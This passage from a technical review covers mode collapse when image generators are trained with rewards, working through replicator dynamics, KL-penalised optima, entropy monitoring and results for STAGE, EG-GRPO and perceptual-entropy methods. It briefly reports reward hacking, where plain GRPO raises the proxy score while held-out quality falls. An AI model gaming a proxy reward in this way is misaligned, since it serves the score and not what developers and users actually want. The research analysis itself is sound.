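Jena and colleagues prove the continuous version of this. The optimum is a point mass, a distribution that produces the single highest-scoring image every time. A flow model with a deterministic sampler would have to turn every starting noise into that same image. The proof assumes nothing about what the reward measures, so even a reward that matched human judgement perfectly would lead the model to produce only the picture people like best.

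Correcting the deficiencies in existing rewards would only change which image scores highest. This conflicts with an earlier diagnosis by Clark and colleagues, who took the collapse they saw with DRaFT as a sign of those deficiencies. They tried to make the reward harder to exploit with dropout, which switches off random parts of the reward network, but the images collapsed even with more than 95% of it switched off. Jena and colleagues point out that averaging over the random choices of which parts to switch off gives another fixed reward, with its own best image.

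The exception is when several images tie for the top score. Any mixture of them is then optimal, including a very varied one. Jena and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the reward isn't flat at its maximum. This assumption is reasonable for a learned score such as PickScore, which rarely gives two images exactly the same number, but poor for rule-based rewards. The text-recognition reward gives 1 to every image with the right lettering, so a model that draws many different storefronts can score as well as one that always draws the same storefront. The proof therefore doesn't show that the model will collapse under this reward, but nothing in the objective prevents collapse.

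The result also describes the optimum over all possible distributions. A real network may be unable to represent that optimum, and training may never get close to it. Jena and colleagues still saw a substantial loss of variety when they trained only a small low-rank addition to the weights (LoRA). How much variety a model loses in practice depends on how quickly it moves towards the optimum.

### How one mode crowds out another

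*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes that movement by sorting the images for a prompt into modes. A mode is a distinct kind of image that fits the prompt, such as one composition or style. Let $w_k$ be the share of images in mode $k$ and $\bar r_k$ their average reward. The overall average reward is $\bar R=\sum_k w_k\bar r_k$.

Consider an idealised update that multiplies the probability of every image by $\exp(\eta\, r(x))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. To first order in $\eta$, the new share of mode $k$ is

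$$w_k' = \frac{w_k(1+\eta\,\bar r_k)}{1+\eta\,\bar R}\approx w_k\big[1+\eta(\bar r_k-\bar R)\big].$$

Subtracting $w_k$, dividing by $\eta$ and letting the step size shrink gives the equation that Liu, Huang and colleagues use:

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\,(\bar r_k-\bar R).$$

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, which describes how a type spreads when it is fitter than average. A mode that scores above the current average grows, which raises the average, so modes that were above it fall below and start to shrink. If one mode has the highest average reward, it is eventually the only one left.

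Take two modes with average rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and equal shares at the start. Dividing each equation by its own $w_k$ and subtracting one from the other cancels $\bar R$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_1}{w_2}=\bar r_1-\bar r_2=0.1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{w_1}{w_2}=e^{0.1t}.$$

| $t$ | Odds of the better mode | Share of the other mode | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.950 |
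| 10 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% | 0.973 |
| 23 | 10 to 1 | 9% | 0.991 |
| 46 | 100 to 1 | 1% | 0.999 |
| 69 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.9999 |

Time here is the sum of the step sizes, so it doesn't translate directly into training steps. Between $t=23$ and $t=46$, the second mode falls from one image in eleven to one in a hundred, while the reward rises by only 0.008, which would look like a plateau on a training curve. With a gap of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same decline would take ten times as long.

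GRPO removes even that delay, at least in a simple case, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If all images in a mode score the same, the standard deviation in this example is $0.1\sqrt{w_1w_2}$. The gap of 0.1 then cancels out, and the log-odds grow at a rate of $1/\sqrt{w_1w_2}$. This rate starts at 2 and reaches about 10 when the odds are 100 to 1, whether the modes differ by 0.1 or by 0.001. In practice, scores also vary within a mode, which raises the standard deviation and slows the growth. Still, near-ties in a learned reward probably protect variety much less than the plain replicator equation suggests.

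### What real gradients do with ties

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the idealised update from the natural policy gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds that PPO takes the same form in the limit of continuous time. Ordinary gradient ascent behaves a little differently, which matters when rewards are tied.

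Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a mixture in which the modes stay fixed and each has an adjustable score, or logit, $\eta_k$. The shares are $w_k=e^{\eta_k}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$. Ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward gives

$$\frac{d\eta_k}{dt}=w_k(\bar r_k-\bar R).$$

In the replicator equation, the logit would change at the rate $\bar r_k-\bar R$. With the extra factor $w_k$, every mode whose average reward is below the best still disappears, but the logit of a common mode changes faster than that of a rare mode with the same average reward.

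Suppose modes A and B both score 1 and have shares of 50% and 30%, while mode C scores 0 and has a share of 20%. The average score is 0.8, so A and B are each 0.2 above it. Under the replicator equation, A and B grow in proportion, and their ratio stays at 5 to 3. Under ordinary gradient ascent, A's logit rises at a rate of 0.10 and B's at 0.06, so A's share grows relative to B's even though they score the same.

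*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the same dynamics and concludes that collapse is unavoidable even between equally good outcomes. That goes a little too far, because if every outcome scores the same, every advantage is zero and so is the expected update. A can outgrow the equally good B only if the model also produces a worse outcome, C. Most models produce some bad images, so this condition usually holds early in training.

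An image generator has no separate logit for each composition. All its modes share the same weights, so training could alter the modes themselves instead of their shares. Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether reweighting can accurately describe how training changes a real network, using Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. On questions with one label, Alice answered correctly and Bob refused, and with another label the roles were reversed. They then rewarded correct answers only on questions with the first label. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with the first label and fell from 40% to zero with the second, although the questions were the same. The model had been built to behave as a mixture, so the experiment doesn't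 establish that image models work this way, but it is a clear case of reward training selecting among existing behaviours.

### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty changes the optimum itself. With a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a penalty coefficient $\beta$, training maximises

$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

The trick, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out briefly, is to move the reward inside the logarithm. Define

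$$p^*(x)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this turns the objective into $\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $p=p^*$. So the optimum is the reference model with each image's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

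For any two images, $Z$ cancels. Let $\Delta r$ be the first image's reward minus the second's, and let the odds be how many times as likely the first image is as the second. Then

$$\text{odds}_{\,\text{optimum}}=e^{\Delta r/\beta}\times\text{odds}_{\,\text{reference}}.$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce either of two images, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At $\beta=0.1$, the higher-reward image becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. At $\beta=0.01$ it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, and at $\beta=0.001$ about $2.7\times10^{43}$ times.

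People can disagree about whether this counts as collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every option the reference model could produce keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but a user is unlikely ever to see a mode that appears once in 22,000 images.

When two images have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so they keep the ratio they had in the reference model. If the reference model draws a lighthouse as a photograph 95% of the time and as a woodcut 5% of the time, and both score the same, the optimum has 19 photographs for every woodcut at any value of $\beta$. He and colleagues consider this a failure because a rare but equally good kind of image stays rare. They also illustrate the trade-off with a very small diffusion model whose target has several high-reward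 clusters. With a large $\beta$ the reward failed to rise, and with a small one the model collapsed severely.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argues that KL-penalised training distorts preferences even when the reward model represents them fully. Suppose people prefer a photograph to a watercolour 70% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, the log-odds of preferring one image equal the difference in reward, so the photograph's reward is higher by $\log(7/3)\approx0.85$. If the reference model produces both equally often, the optimum is 70% photographs at $\beta=1$ and 84% at $\beta=0.5$. At $\beta=0.1$ it is about 4,800 photographs per watercolour, so the 30% who prefer watercolours would practically never get one.

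### The case that collapse is the intended solution

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude more generally that the optimum $p^*$ can itself lack variety. They call a solution multimodal if every high-reward output has a high probability, and $p^*$ can fail to meet this definition in two situations that are common in practice. When the KL penalty is weak, small differences in reward become very large differences in probability. When rewards are equal, $p^*$ keeps the imbalances of the reference model. A model that has lost its variety may therefore have solved the problem its developers set, in which case better optimisation would bring it closer to the collapsed optimum.

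On this account $\beta$ does something narrower than preserving variety. It settles the trade between a mode that scores well and a mode that the reference model favours, and the two are equally likely at only one value:

$$\beta=\frac{r(x_2)-r(x_1)}{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_1)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}.$$

In one of their simulations, a common mode has reward 0.75 and log-probability −4.05, and a rarer mode has reward 1.0 and log-probability −5.95. The formula gives $\beta\approx0.13$ as the value that balances the two, and the preferred mode did switch between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$. With three or more modes, generally no single value of $\beta$ balances them all.

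GRPO's standardised scores probably make the target narrower than $\beta$ suggests. Dividing the reward by a standard deviation $s$ has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. Flow-GRPO used $\beta=0.04$ for object composition. If the scores in a group had a standard deviation of 0.05 (a made-up figure), the effective coefficient would be 0.002, and a reward gap of 0.1 would become a factor of about $5\times10^{21}$. As the images in a group become more alike, their scores also tend to converge, which weakens the penalty further. Training runs usually stop well before reaching this optimum, so these numbers show the direction in which training pushes a model rather than its final state.

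GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the reward so that the target is varied. The method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for what counts as a good output. Among the good outputs in a batch, it picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, the anchor $z$. Every good output $y$ then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big),$$

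and the rest keep their original scores. Putting this into the formula for $p^*$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all good outputs become equally likely. In effect, a good output earns a bonus for being rare.

In tests on language models and on models that design molecules, MARA increased variety without lowering quality. Applying it to image models raises two difficulties. First, it requires the reference model's probability for a finished output, which an autoregressive image model can compute but a diffusion model can't compute exactly. Second, its bonus is largest for images that score well and that the reference model would almost never produce, which include many hacked images when the reward is imperfect.

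### Is reverse KL to blame?

Another proposed explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. The divergence is called "reverse" when the model $p$ comes before the target $q$, as in $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$. It penalises the model heavily for producing samples that are rare under the target, but only lightly for missing part of the target. A single bell curve fitted this way to a target with two separate peaks settles on one of them, which is why the reverse divergence is called "mode-seeking". Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues attribute the loss of variety in language models to this property, and Tan and colleagues make the same argument for flow models.

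Tan and colleagues start from the distribution $p_A$ obtained by multiplying the old policy's probabilities by $\exp(A)$, where $A$ is the advantage, and rescaling. They show that the policy gradient equals the gradient of

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_A)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}).$$

Both divergences take the model's distribution as their first argument, so the paper concludes that the update is mode-seeking. The second term keeps the policy close to the old one.

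The identity is correct but doesn't support that reading. Training maximises this expression, and the second divergence has a plus sign, so that term favours moving away from the old policy. Its gradient is zero at the start of an update, and clipping limits the movement later. Expanding the two divergences also cancels everything specific to them, leaving the expected advantage minus a constant, which is the same average as before.

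The target $p_A$ isn't collapsed either. Suppose the old policy has three modes with shares of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the first two are equally good while the third is worse. Standardised advantages of 0.5, 0.5 and −2 would fit this case. Multiplying each share by $\exp(A)$ and rescaling gives 49%, 49% and 2%. A model that matched this target would keep both good modes and nearly drop the bad one.

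Whether a model can match the target depends on how flexible the model is. GX-Chen and colleagues fitted a two-peaked target with a single bell curve and also with a distribution that could take any shape. Minimising the reverse divergence lost a peak only with the bell curve. An image model that already produces many compositions for a prompt is more like the flexible distribution. They also found that penalising the "forward" divergence from the reference model doesn't guarantee variety, because it leads to a different optimum that can be just as concentrated.

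Concentration comes from repetition. In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026), each step of an idealised algorithm reweights the current policy and rescales it. The next step starts from the result. After $n$ rounds with step size $\eta$, the factors have multiplied to

$$p_n(x)\propto p_0(x)\,\exp\big(n\eta\,r(x)\big),$$

which is exactly the KL-penalised optimum with $\beta=1/(n\eta)$. With a step size of 1 and a gap of 0.1, one round changes even odds to 1.1 to 1. After 10 rounds they are 2.7 to 1, as at $\beta=0.1$, and after 100 rounds they are 22,000 to 1, as at $\beta=0.01$. Training without a penalty therefore behaves like training with a penalty that keeps getting weaker. A fixed reference model halts the process at the chosen $\beta$.

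Moving the reference model can therefore undo its protection. In GARDO, He and colleagues periodically replace it with a recent snapshot of the policy so that learning doesn't stall. If each stage ran to its optimum at $\beta=0.1$, it would multiply the odds by about 2.7, and ten stages would again bring them to 22,000 to 1. This calculation ignores GARDO's separate term for encouraging variety.

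### What small groups add

These results all concern averages over unlimited samples. A real update uses one small group of images per prompt, and a mode missing from that group is not directly reinforced, however high its reward. With the 24 images per group that Flow-GRPO uses, a mode that makes up 2% of the model's samples is absent from about 62% of groups. In those cases, training raises and lowers the probabilities of the sampled images, and the missing mode's probability changes only because all images share the same model weights.

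When the rare mode appears, it is usually in a single image, and that image's score determines whether training strengthens or weakens the mode. If the image happens to have a distorted hand, training can make its composition less likely even though that composition is good on average. Over many updates, these chance differences in score can eliminate one of two equally good modes, even where the replicator equation would preserve both.

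Sinha and colleagues argue that collapse doesn't depend on finite samples, and the mathematics supports this for modes with unequal rewards. In their clearest experiment, however, the rewards were equal. They used GRPO to train a policy to move around a two-dimensional grid with several equally rewarding regions, and the policy concentrated on one region despite an added bonus for randomness. The average reward is the same whichever of these regions the policy favours, so the collapse must have come from ordinary gradients amplifying a small lead, from chance in the sampling, or from both. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

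Sampling also makes collapse hard to reverse. Once a mode has fallen to one in 22,000 images for a prompt, only about one in 900 groups of 24 images will include it. Even if developers then switched to a reward that favoured it, training would have almost no examples to reinforce.

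## What policy entropy shows, and what happens when it is kept up

A mode that has almost vanished from a model's samples gets almost no reinforcement, so developers would like a warning before that happens. People who train language models usually watch the policy entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a choice among options with probabilities $p_j$ it is

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,$$

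which is zero when one option is certain and largest when all options are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

Policy entropy is the entropy of a single generation step, given everything generated so far. Output entropy, which mode collapse reduces, is the entropy of the finished images for a prompt. Output entropy is often impossible to calculate, and policy entropy can stand in for it only in types of model where the two move together.

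### Entropy as a budget

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the case for watching entropy in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained eleven language models from four families, using three reinforcement learning algorithms and no KL penalty. Policy entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept sliding towards zero, while performance on validation problems rose. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain. A simple curve fitted the results:

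$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $R$ is performance, $H$ is policy entropy and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. At $H=0$ the exponential equals 1, so performance can't rise above $b-a$. On this view, training trades entropy for performance and stalls when the entropy is exhausted.

The two percentages agree with the formula. Suppose a model starts at 0.35 nats (a made-up figure). Losing 73% of that leaves 0.0945 nats, and the share of the possible gain already made is

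$$\frac{e^{0.35}-e^{0.0945}}{e^{0.35}-1}=\frac{1.419-1.099}{0.419}\approx 76\%,$$

whatever the values of $a$ and $b$.

Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. A small update changes the logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, and to first order

$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z(a)\big),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of token $a$ and $\Delta z(a)$ is the change in its logit. In policy-gradient methods that change is proportional to the advantage. Take a model that chooses between two words with probabilities of 90% and 10%, which is an entropy of 0.33 nats. If training raises the common word to 95%, the entropy falls to 0.20. If training instead raises the rare word to 20%, it increases to 0.50. In the experiments the covariance was positive for most of training, meaning that the model was mostly reinforcing tokens it already favoured.

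This suggests intervening on the few tokens with the highest covariance. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a small number of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe*, which documents Cui and colleagues' code, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

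GRPO's clipping also affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the upper limit on the probability ratio, which restrains tokens with positive advantages, lowers entropy, while the lower limit raises it. Clip-Higher, another common remedy for falling entropy, therefore loosens the upper limit.

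The fitted curve describes runs in which nobody controlled the entropy, so it doesn't prove that entropy has to fall for performance to improve. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) argues that entropy falls by default once updates with positive advantages dominate, but that an algorithm that selects which updates to apply can raise the reward and keep the entropy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, against 77.2% for the best method. The ranking of methods changed with model size and metric and didn't follow their entropy. Intervening on entropy also carried a risk, since one Clip-Cov run fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000 and never recovered.

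The oldest remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the objective, but *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) finds that this helps language models little or not at all. The paper attributes this to the huge number of possible responses, very few of which are good. Even in language models, then, low entropy is a reason to look more closely, but the level of entropy alone doesn't show whether training has gone wrong.

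### Token entropy in autoregressive image models

An autoregressive image model also assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the entropy formula above applies at each position in the image. The token entropy of an image is the average of these values over all positions, as *No Free Lunch* (2025) computes it for text. Because the entropies of successive choices add up, the output entropy of a sequence of $T$ tokens is exactly $T$ times the expected token entropy. A model that has exhausted its token entropy therefore produces only one image per prompt.

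Average token entropy is still a poor guide to the variety people can see. Suppose an image has 576 tokens and the model is equally likely to use either of two compositions. That choice adds 0.69 nats of entropy to the whole image, or 0.0012 nats per token. The model could lose one of the compositions without any noticeable change in its average token entropy. It could also keep both compositions but lose a lot of token entropy by drawing every lawn with the same texture.

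*STAGE* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied token entropy while training Janus-Pro 7B, an autoregressive image model, with GRPO on the GenEval reward. Training ran for 1,600 steps, with eight prompts per step and eight images per prompt. The entropy swung up and down instead of falling toward zero as it had in Cui and colleagues' runs, and the KL divergence from the reference model grew rapidly. With a high learning rate and a weak KL penalty, the model gradually lost the ability to draw objects such as bicycles.

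Ma and colleagues blame the coarseness of the reward. GenEval's checker gives the same score to very different pictures as long as the right objects are present, so for many prompts the reward hardly constrains the token probabilities. When they used smoother rewards, such as text recognition or a mixture that included HPS, the entropy fell steadily and the scores improved.

Some loss of entropy may even be desirable. Ma and colleagues sampled from a fixed model at different temperatures, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. High temperatures damaged the structure of objects and lowered GenEval scores. Very low temperatures reduced variety, along with HPS and ImageReward. The best range lay between the two extremes, so their remedy holds entropy near its original level instead of maximising it. For each image $i$, they compute the average token entropy under the reference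 model and under the current policy, and add a reward based on the gap:

$$R_i^{\text{ent}}=\frac{1}{1+(\mathcal H_{\text{ref}}-\mathcal H_\theta)^2}.$$

This equals 1 when the entropies match and 0.5 when they differ by one nat in either direction. It has a weight of 0.4 and goes only to the images with the highest reward in their group.

The entropy reward's weight of 0.4 has no effect when all eight images in a group satisfy the checker. Their ordinary rewards are then equal, and GRPO would learn nothing from them without the entropy reward. With it, the rewards differ only because of small differences in entropy, so the model trains on entropy alone in these groups. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the 0.4 and scales those differences up to full-sized advantages.

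STAGE's second component deals with contradictory gradients. Images for the same prompt often share a nearly identical background, such as a patch of sky. If one image has a positive advantage and another a negative one, GRPO makes that background both more and less likely. STAGE compares tokens at the same position across images with opposite advantages. Where the tokens are similar, it shrinks the update and strengthens the KL penalty.

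| Janus-Pro 7B | GenEval (proxy) | ImageReward | HPS | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.78 | 0.76 | 28.64 | 5.68 |
| GRPO | 0.86 | 0.67 | 28.49 | 5.55 |
| GRPO + entropy reward | 0.87 | 0.74 | 28.72 | 5.65 |
| Full STAGE | 0.88 | 0.80 | 28.72 | 5.65 |

These results are from the final checkpoints. The best checkpoint of the full method reached 0.89, the headline result. Plain GRPO accounts for 0.08 of that improvement, and the entropy reward adds only 0.01. The entropy reward did more for held-out quality. Under plain GRPO, all three held-out scores fell below those of the untrained model, a mild case of reward hacking, and adding the entropy reward recovered most or all of the loss.

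The effect was much larger on the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. GRPO alone lowered its GenEval score from 0.64 to 0.57, whereas GRPO with the entropy reward raised it to 0.78. However, Ma and colleagues reused the 7B model's hyperparameters and suggest that this may have caused the collapse, so a lower learning rate might also have prevented it.

When the entropy term was a separate loss instead of a reward, entropy climbed late in training however small the term's coefficient was. Training became less stable when every image received the entropy reward, probably because a bad image could be rewarded for having the right entropy.

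Ma and colleagues didn't measure diversity with a numerical score. Their example images are more varied than plain GRPO's in some cases and less varied in others, and they recommend short training runs to avoid losing diversity. Their results are therefore evidence that steadier entropy protects image quality, but only weak evidence that it prevents mode collapse.

### Lowering token entropy on purpose

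Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis*, took nearly the opposite approach with the same base model. In their setup, Janus-Pro 7B writes a plan for the picture in words, then generates the image tokens. Writing a plan widened the range of token entropies across images, and GRPO training then narrowed and lowered that range. Images with lower average token entropy tended to score higher, as did prompts whose entropy varied little between repeated samples.

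Entropy-guided GRPO (EG-GRPO) ranks the tokens of each sequence by entropy, separately for the plan and the image. It sets the advantage to zero for the most certain 20% of tokens, which leaves only the KL penalty. For the most uncertain 50%, it adds a bonus to the advantage proportional to each token's entropy.

This entropy bonus raises the probability of whichever token the sampler drew at an uncertain position. Despite its name, it doesn't reward the model for being uncertain. The size of the bonus depends only on the tokens that came before, so averaged over all possible draws, it doesn't shift probability toward any particular token. But each update uses only a few draws and makes those tokens more likely. Over many updates, this kind of random drift tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens. That would fit the finding that token entropy was lower and less variable than in T2I-R1,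 the plain GRPO version, especially for image tokens.

Quality improved slightly. On T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts that combine several objects and attributes, the colour score rose from 82.58 to 84.11 and the shape score from 58.67 to 60.88. But applying the method only to image tokens lowered these scores to 79.25 and 53.73, which makes it less likely that lower image-token entropy caused the improvement.

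Song and colleagues report a Vendi score of 2.593 for EG-GRPO and 2.592 for T2I-R1, on a subset of samples where the two had similar quality. Token entropy can therefore fall further without a measurable loss of variety, as the arithmetic of compositions and textures would suggest. But T2I-R1 had already been trained with GRPO, so this comparison doesn't show how much variety both models had lost relative to Janus-Pro. In a separate measurement during plain GRPO training, the score fell from 2.7305 at step 100 to 2.7159 at step 800, about half a percent. That measurement doesn't cover the first 100 steps, and in Cui and colleagues' language models most of the entropy disappeared early.

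STAGE improved on plain GRPO by holding token entropy near the reference model's, while EG-GRPO improved on it by pushing token entropy lower. The level of token entropy evidently doesn't determine how good or how varied the images are.

### Why step entropy stays constant in a flow model

In a flow model the relationship breaks down completely. Reward training uses the noisy sampler described earlier, in which one step of size $h$ is

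$$x_{t-h}=\mu_\theta(x_t,c)+\sigma_t\sqrt h\,\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

Training changes only the mean $\mu_\theta$, because the noise schedule fixes the variance $\sigma_t^2h$. For a latent with $d$ dimensions, the log-probability of the draw is

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-h}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\|x_{t-h}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2h}-\frac d2\log(2\pi\sigma_t^2h).$$

Tan and colleagues substitute the sampling rule into this formula. The difference $x_{t-h}-\mu_\theta$ is just $\sigma_t\sqrt h\,\xi$, so the first term becomes $-\|\xi\|^2/2$ and the network's output cancels. The average of $\|\xi\|^2$ is $d$, because it is a sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables. Entropy is the average of minus the log-probability, which gives

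$$H_t=\frac d2\big(1+\log(2\pi\sigma_t^2h)\big).$$

This expression does not depend on the trained weights, so reward training can move the centre of each step anywhere without changing the step's entropy. The same holds for diffusion models trained with DDPO, where a schedule also sets the variance. In Tan and colleagues' runs, entropy in the latent space stayed almost flat while the variance of the images' reward features fell.

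A small example shows the gap between step entropy and output entropy. The "image" is a single number, generated in one step from standard normal starting noise $z$, with step noise of standard deviation 0.1. Before training, the network sends every positive $z$ to a mean of $+2$ and every negative $z$ to a mean of $-2$, so the two modes are equally common. Suppose the reward slightly favours $+2$, and training continues until the network sends every $z$ to a mean of $+2$.

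| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Images near +2 | 50% | 100% |
| Images near −2 | 50% | 0% |
| Step entropy (nats) | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Output entropy (nats) | −0.19 | −0.88 |

The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative. The sampler adds as much randomness as before, but the starting noise no longer affects which mode appears.

The missing 0.69 nats haven't disappeared from the process as a whole. Tan and colleagues show that the entropy of the full path, from starting noise to image, is the entropy of the starting noise plus the sum of the step entropies, so it is constant too. Output entropy is what remains after subtracting the uncertainty about the path that is left once the image is known:

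$$H(\text{image})=H(\text{path})-H(\text{path}\mid\text{image}).$$

The image reveals the sign of $z$ before training but not afterwards, and that uncertainty is exactly one bit. In an autoregressive model, the token sequence is itself the path, so nothing is subtracted, and a fall in token entropy is a fall in output entropy.

"Entropy exhaustion" can therefore literally describe an autoregressive image model. In a flow model with a fixed schedule, step entropy can't run out, so the phrase only makes sense for output entropy. Calculating output entropy would require the probability of a finished image, which involves the intractable sum over paths. A developer who monitors step entropy in such a model would see no change even if its outputs collapsed completely.

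### Perceptual entropy

Tan and colleagues' answer is to measure the randomness of a step by its effect on image features. Let $\phi$ be the operation that decodes a latent into pixels and passes the result through a vision network, such as PickScore's encoder or DINO. Let $m$ be the mean of the step under the policy that generated the sample. Perceptual entropy replaces the distance between latents with the distance between features:

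$$H_{\text{perc}}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\|\phi(x_{t-h})-\phi(m)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2h}\right]+\frac d2\log(2\pi\sigma_t^2h).$$

This quantity isn't a true entropy, because the formula leaves out the correction for how $\phi$ stretches the space, which would take a lot of computation. Tan and colleagues call it heuristic and justify it with an approximation. When the steps are small and the encoder is smooth, the features of the average latent are close to the average of the features, so the numerator is approximately the variance of the features given the current latent.

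Even then, perceptual entropy measures only one of the two sources of variety in finished images. It measures how much each step scatters around its centre, but not how much the centres differ between starting noises. In the one-number example, training removed all the variety between centres and none of the scatter.

For small steps, the feature difference is roughly $J(x_{t-h}-m)$, where $J$ is the matrix of $\phi$'s derivatives at $m$. The variance cancels when we average over the noise, and the expectation becomes $\tfrac12\|J\|^2$, so perceptual entropy mainly reflects how much the features change when the latent changes slightly. Suppose that in the example the features have a slope of 3 near $+2$ and a slope of 1 near $-2$. The expectation is then 4.5 at the first mode and 0.5 at the second, so it averages 2.5 before training and rises to 4.5 after the collapse.

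The definition does not rule this out for images, so the case for perceptual entropy depends on experiments. When Tan and colleagues trained flow models, they found that perceptual entropy fell as the reward rose, and that Cui and colleagues' curve fitted the relation.

They built two methods on it. Perceptual Entropy Constraint (Perc-EC, or PEC) adds perceptual entropy to each image's reward:

$$\tilde R=R-\lambda\,\mathbb E_t\big[\log p^{\text{perc}}\big],$$

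where $p^{\text{perc}}$ is the normal density in feature space that underlies $H_{\text{perc}}$. When they added the term as a separate loss, its gradients competed with those of the reward and training became unstable, much as Ma and colleagues found with token entropy. The other method, Perc-VC (PCVAE in the paper), penalises the divergence between the feature-space density and the density in the latent space:

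$$\tilde R=R-\lambda\,\mathbb E_t\big[\log p^{\text{perc}}-\log p^{\text{latent}}\big].$$

Tan and colleagues present this as anchoring the collapsing feature space to the latent space, which doesn't collapse. But they also prove that the average of $\log p^{\text{latent}}$ is constant, so the two methods reward the same thing on average. Unlike the other method, Perc-VC corrects each image's score for the size of its random noise, which could make the signal less noisy.

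### Results on FLUX

Tan and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore with each method, including versions of the language-model remedies that use perceptual entropy instead of step entropy. The table shows some of their raw scores. The Vendi scores come from 30 images for each of 400 prompts, so they aren't comparable with the scores given earlier for the same model.

| Method | Entropy measured in | PickScore (proxy) | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Vendi, CLIP | Vendi, DINO |
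|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX | – | 0.226 | 5.837 | 1.089 | 13.45 | 27.05 |
| Flow-GRPO | – | 0.243 | 6.305 | 1.375 | 7.18 | 16.91 |
| Flow-GRPO + KL penalty | – | 0.233 | 5.998 | 1.289 | 12.32 | 25.42 |
| Clip-Higher | – | 0.240 | 6.273 | 1.367 | 7.25 | 15.51 |
| Entropy bonus | latents | 0.240 | 5.965 | 1.362 | 9.15 | 20.02 |
| Entropy bonus | PickScore features | 0.239 | 6.079 | 1.365 | 10.71 | 25.75 |
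| Clip-Cov | latents | 0.241 | 6.128 | 1.426 | 10.17 | 17.73 |
| Clip-Cov | PickScore features | 0.242 | 6.153 | 1.448 | 10.08 | 25.21 |
| KL-Cov | latents | 0.243 | 6.143 | 1.431 | 8.71 | 17.22 |
| KL-Cov | PickScore features | 0.243 | 6.296 | 1.474 | 9.96 | 23.82 |
| Perc-VC, weight 0.03 | PickScore features | 0.246 | 6.388 | 1.489 | 9.44 | 19.88 |
| Perc-VC, weight 0.10 | PickScore features | 0.240 | 6.211 | 1.335 | 11.69 | 27.63 |
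| Perc-EC, weight 0.05 | PickScore features | 0.240 | 6.412 | 1.446 | 10.73 | 26.11 |
| Perc-EC, weight 0.10 | PickScore features | 0.235 | 6.242 | 1.340 | 12.99 | 27.22 |
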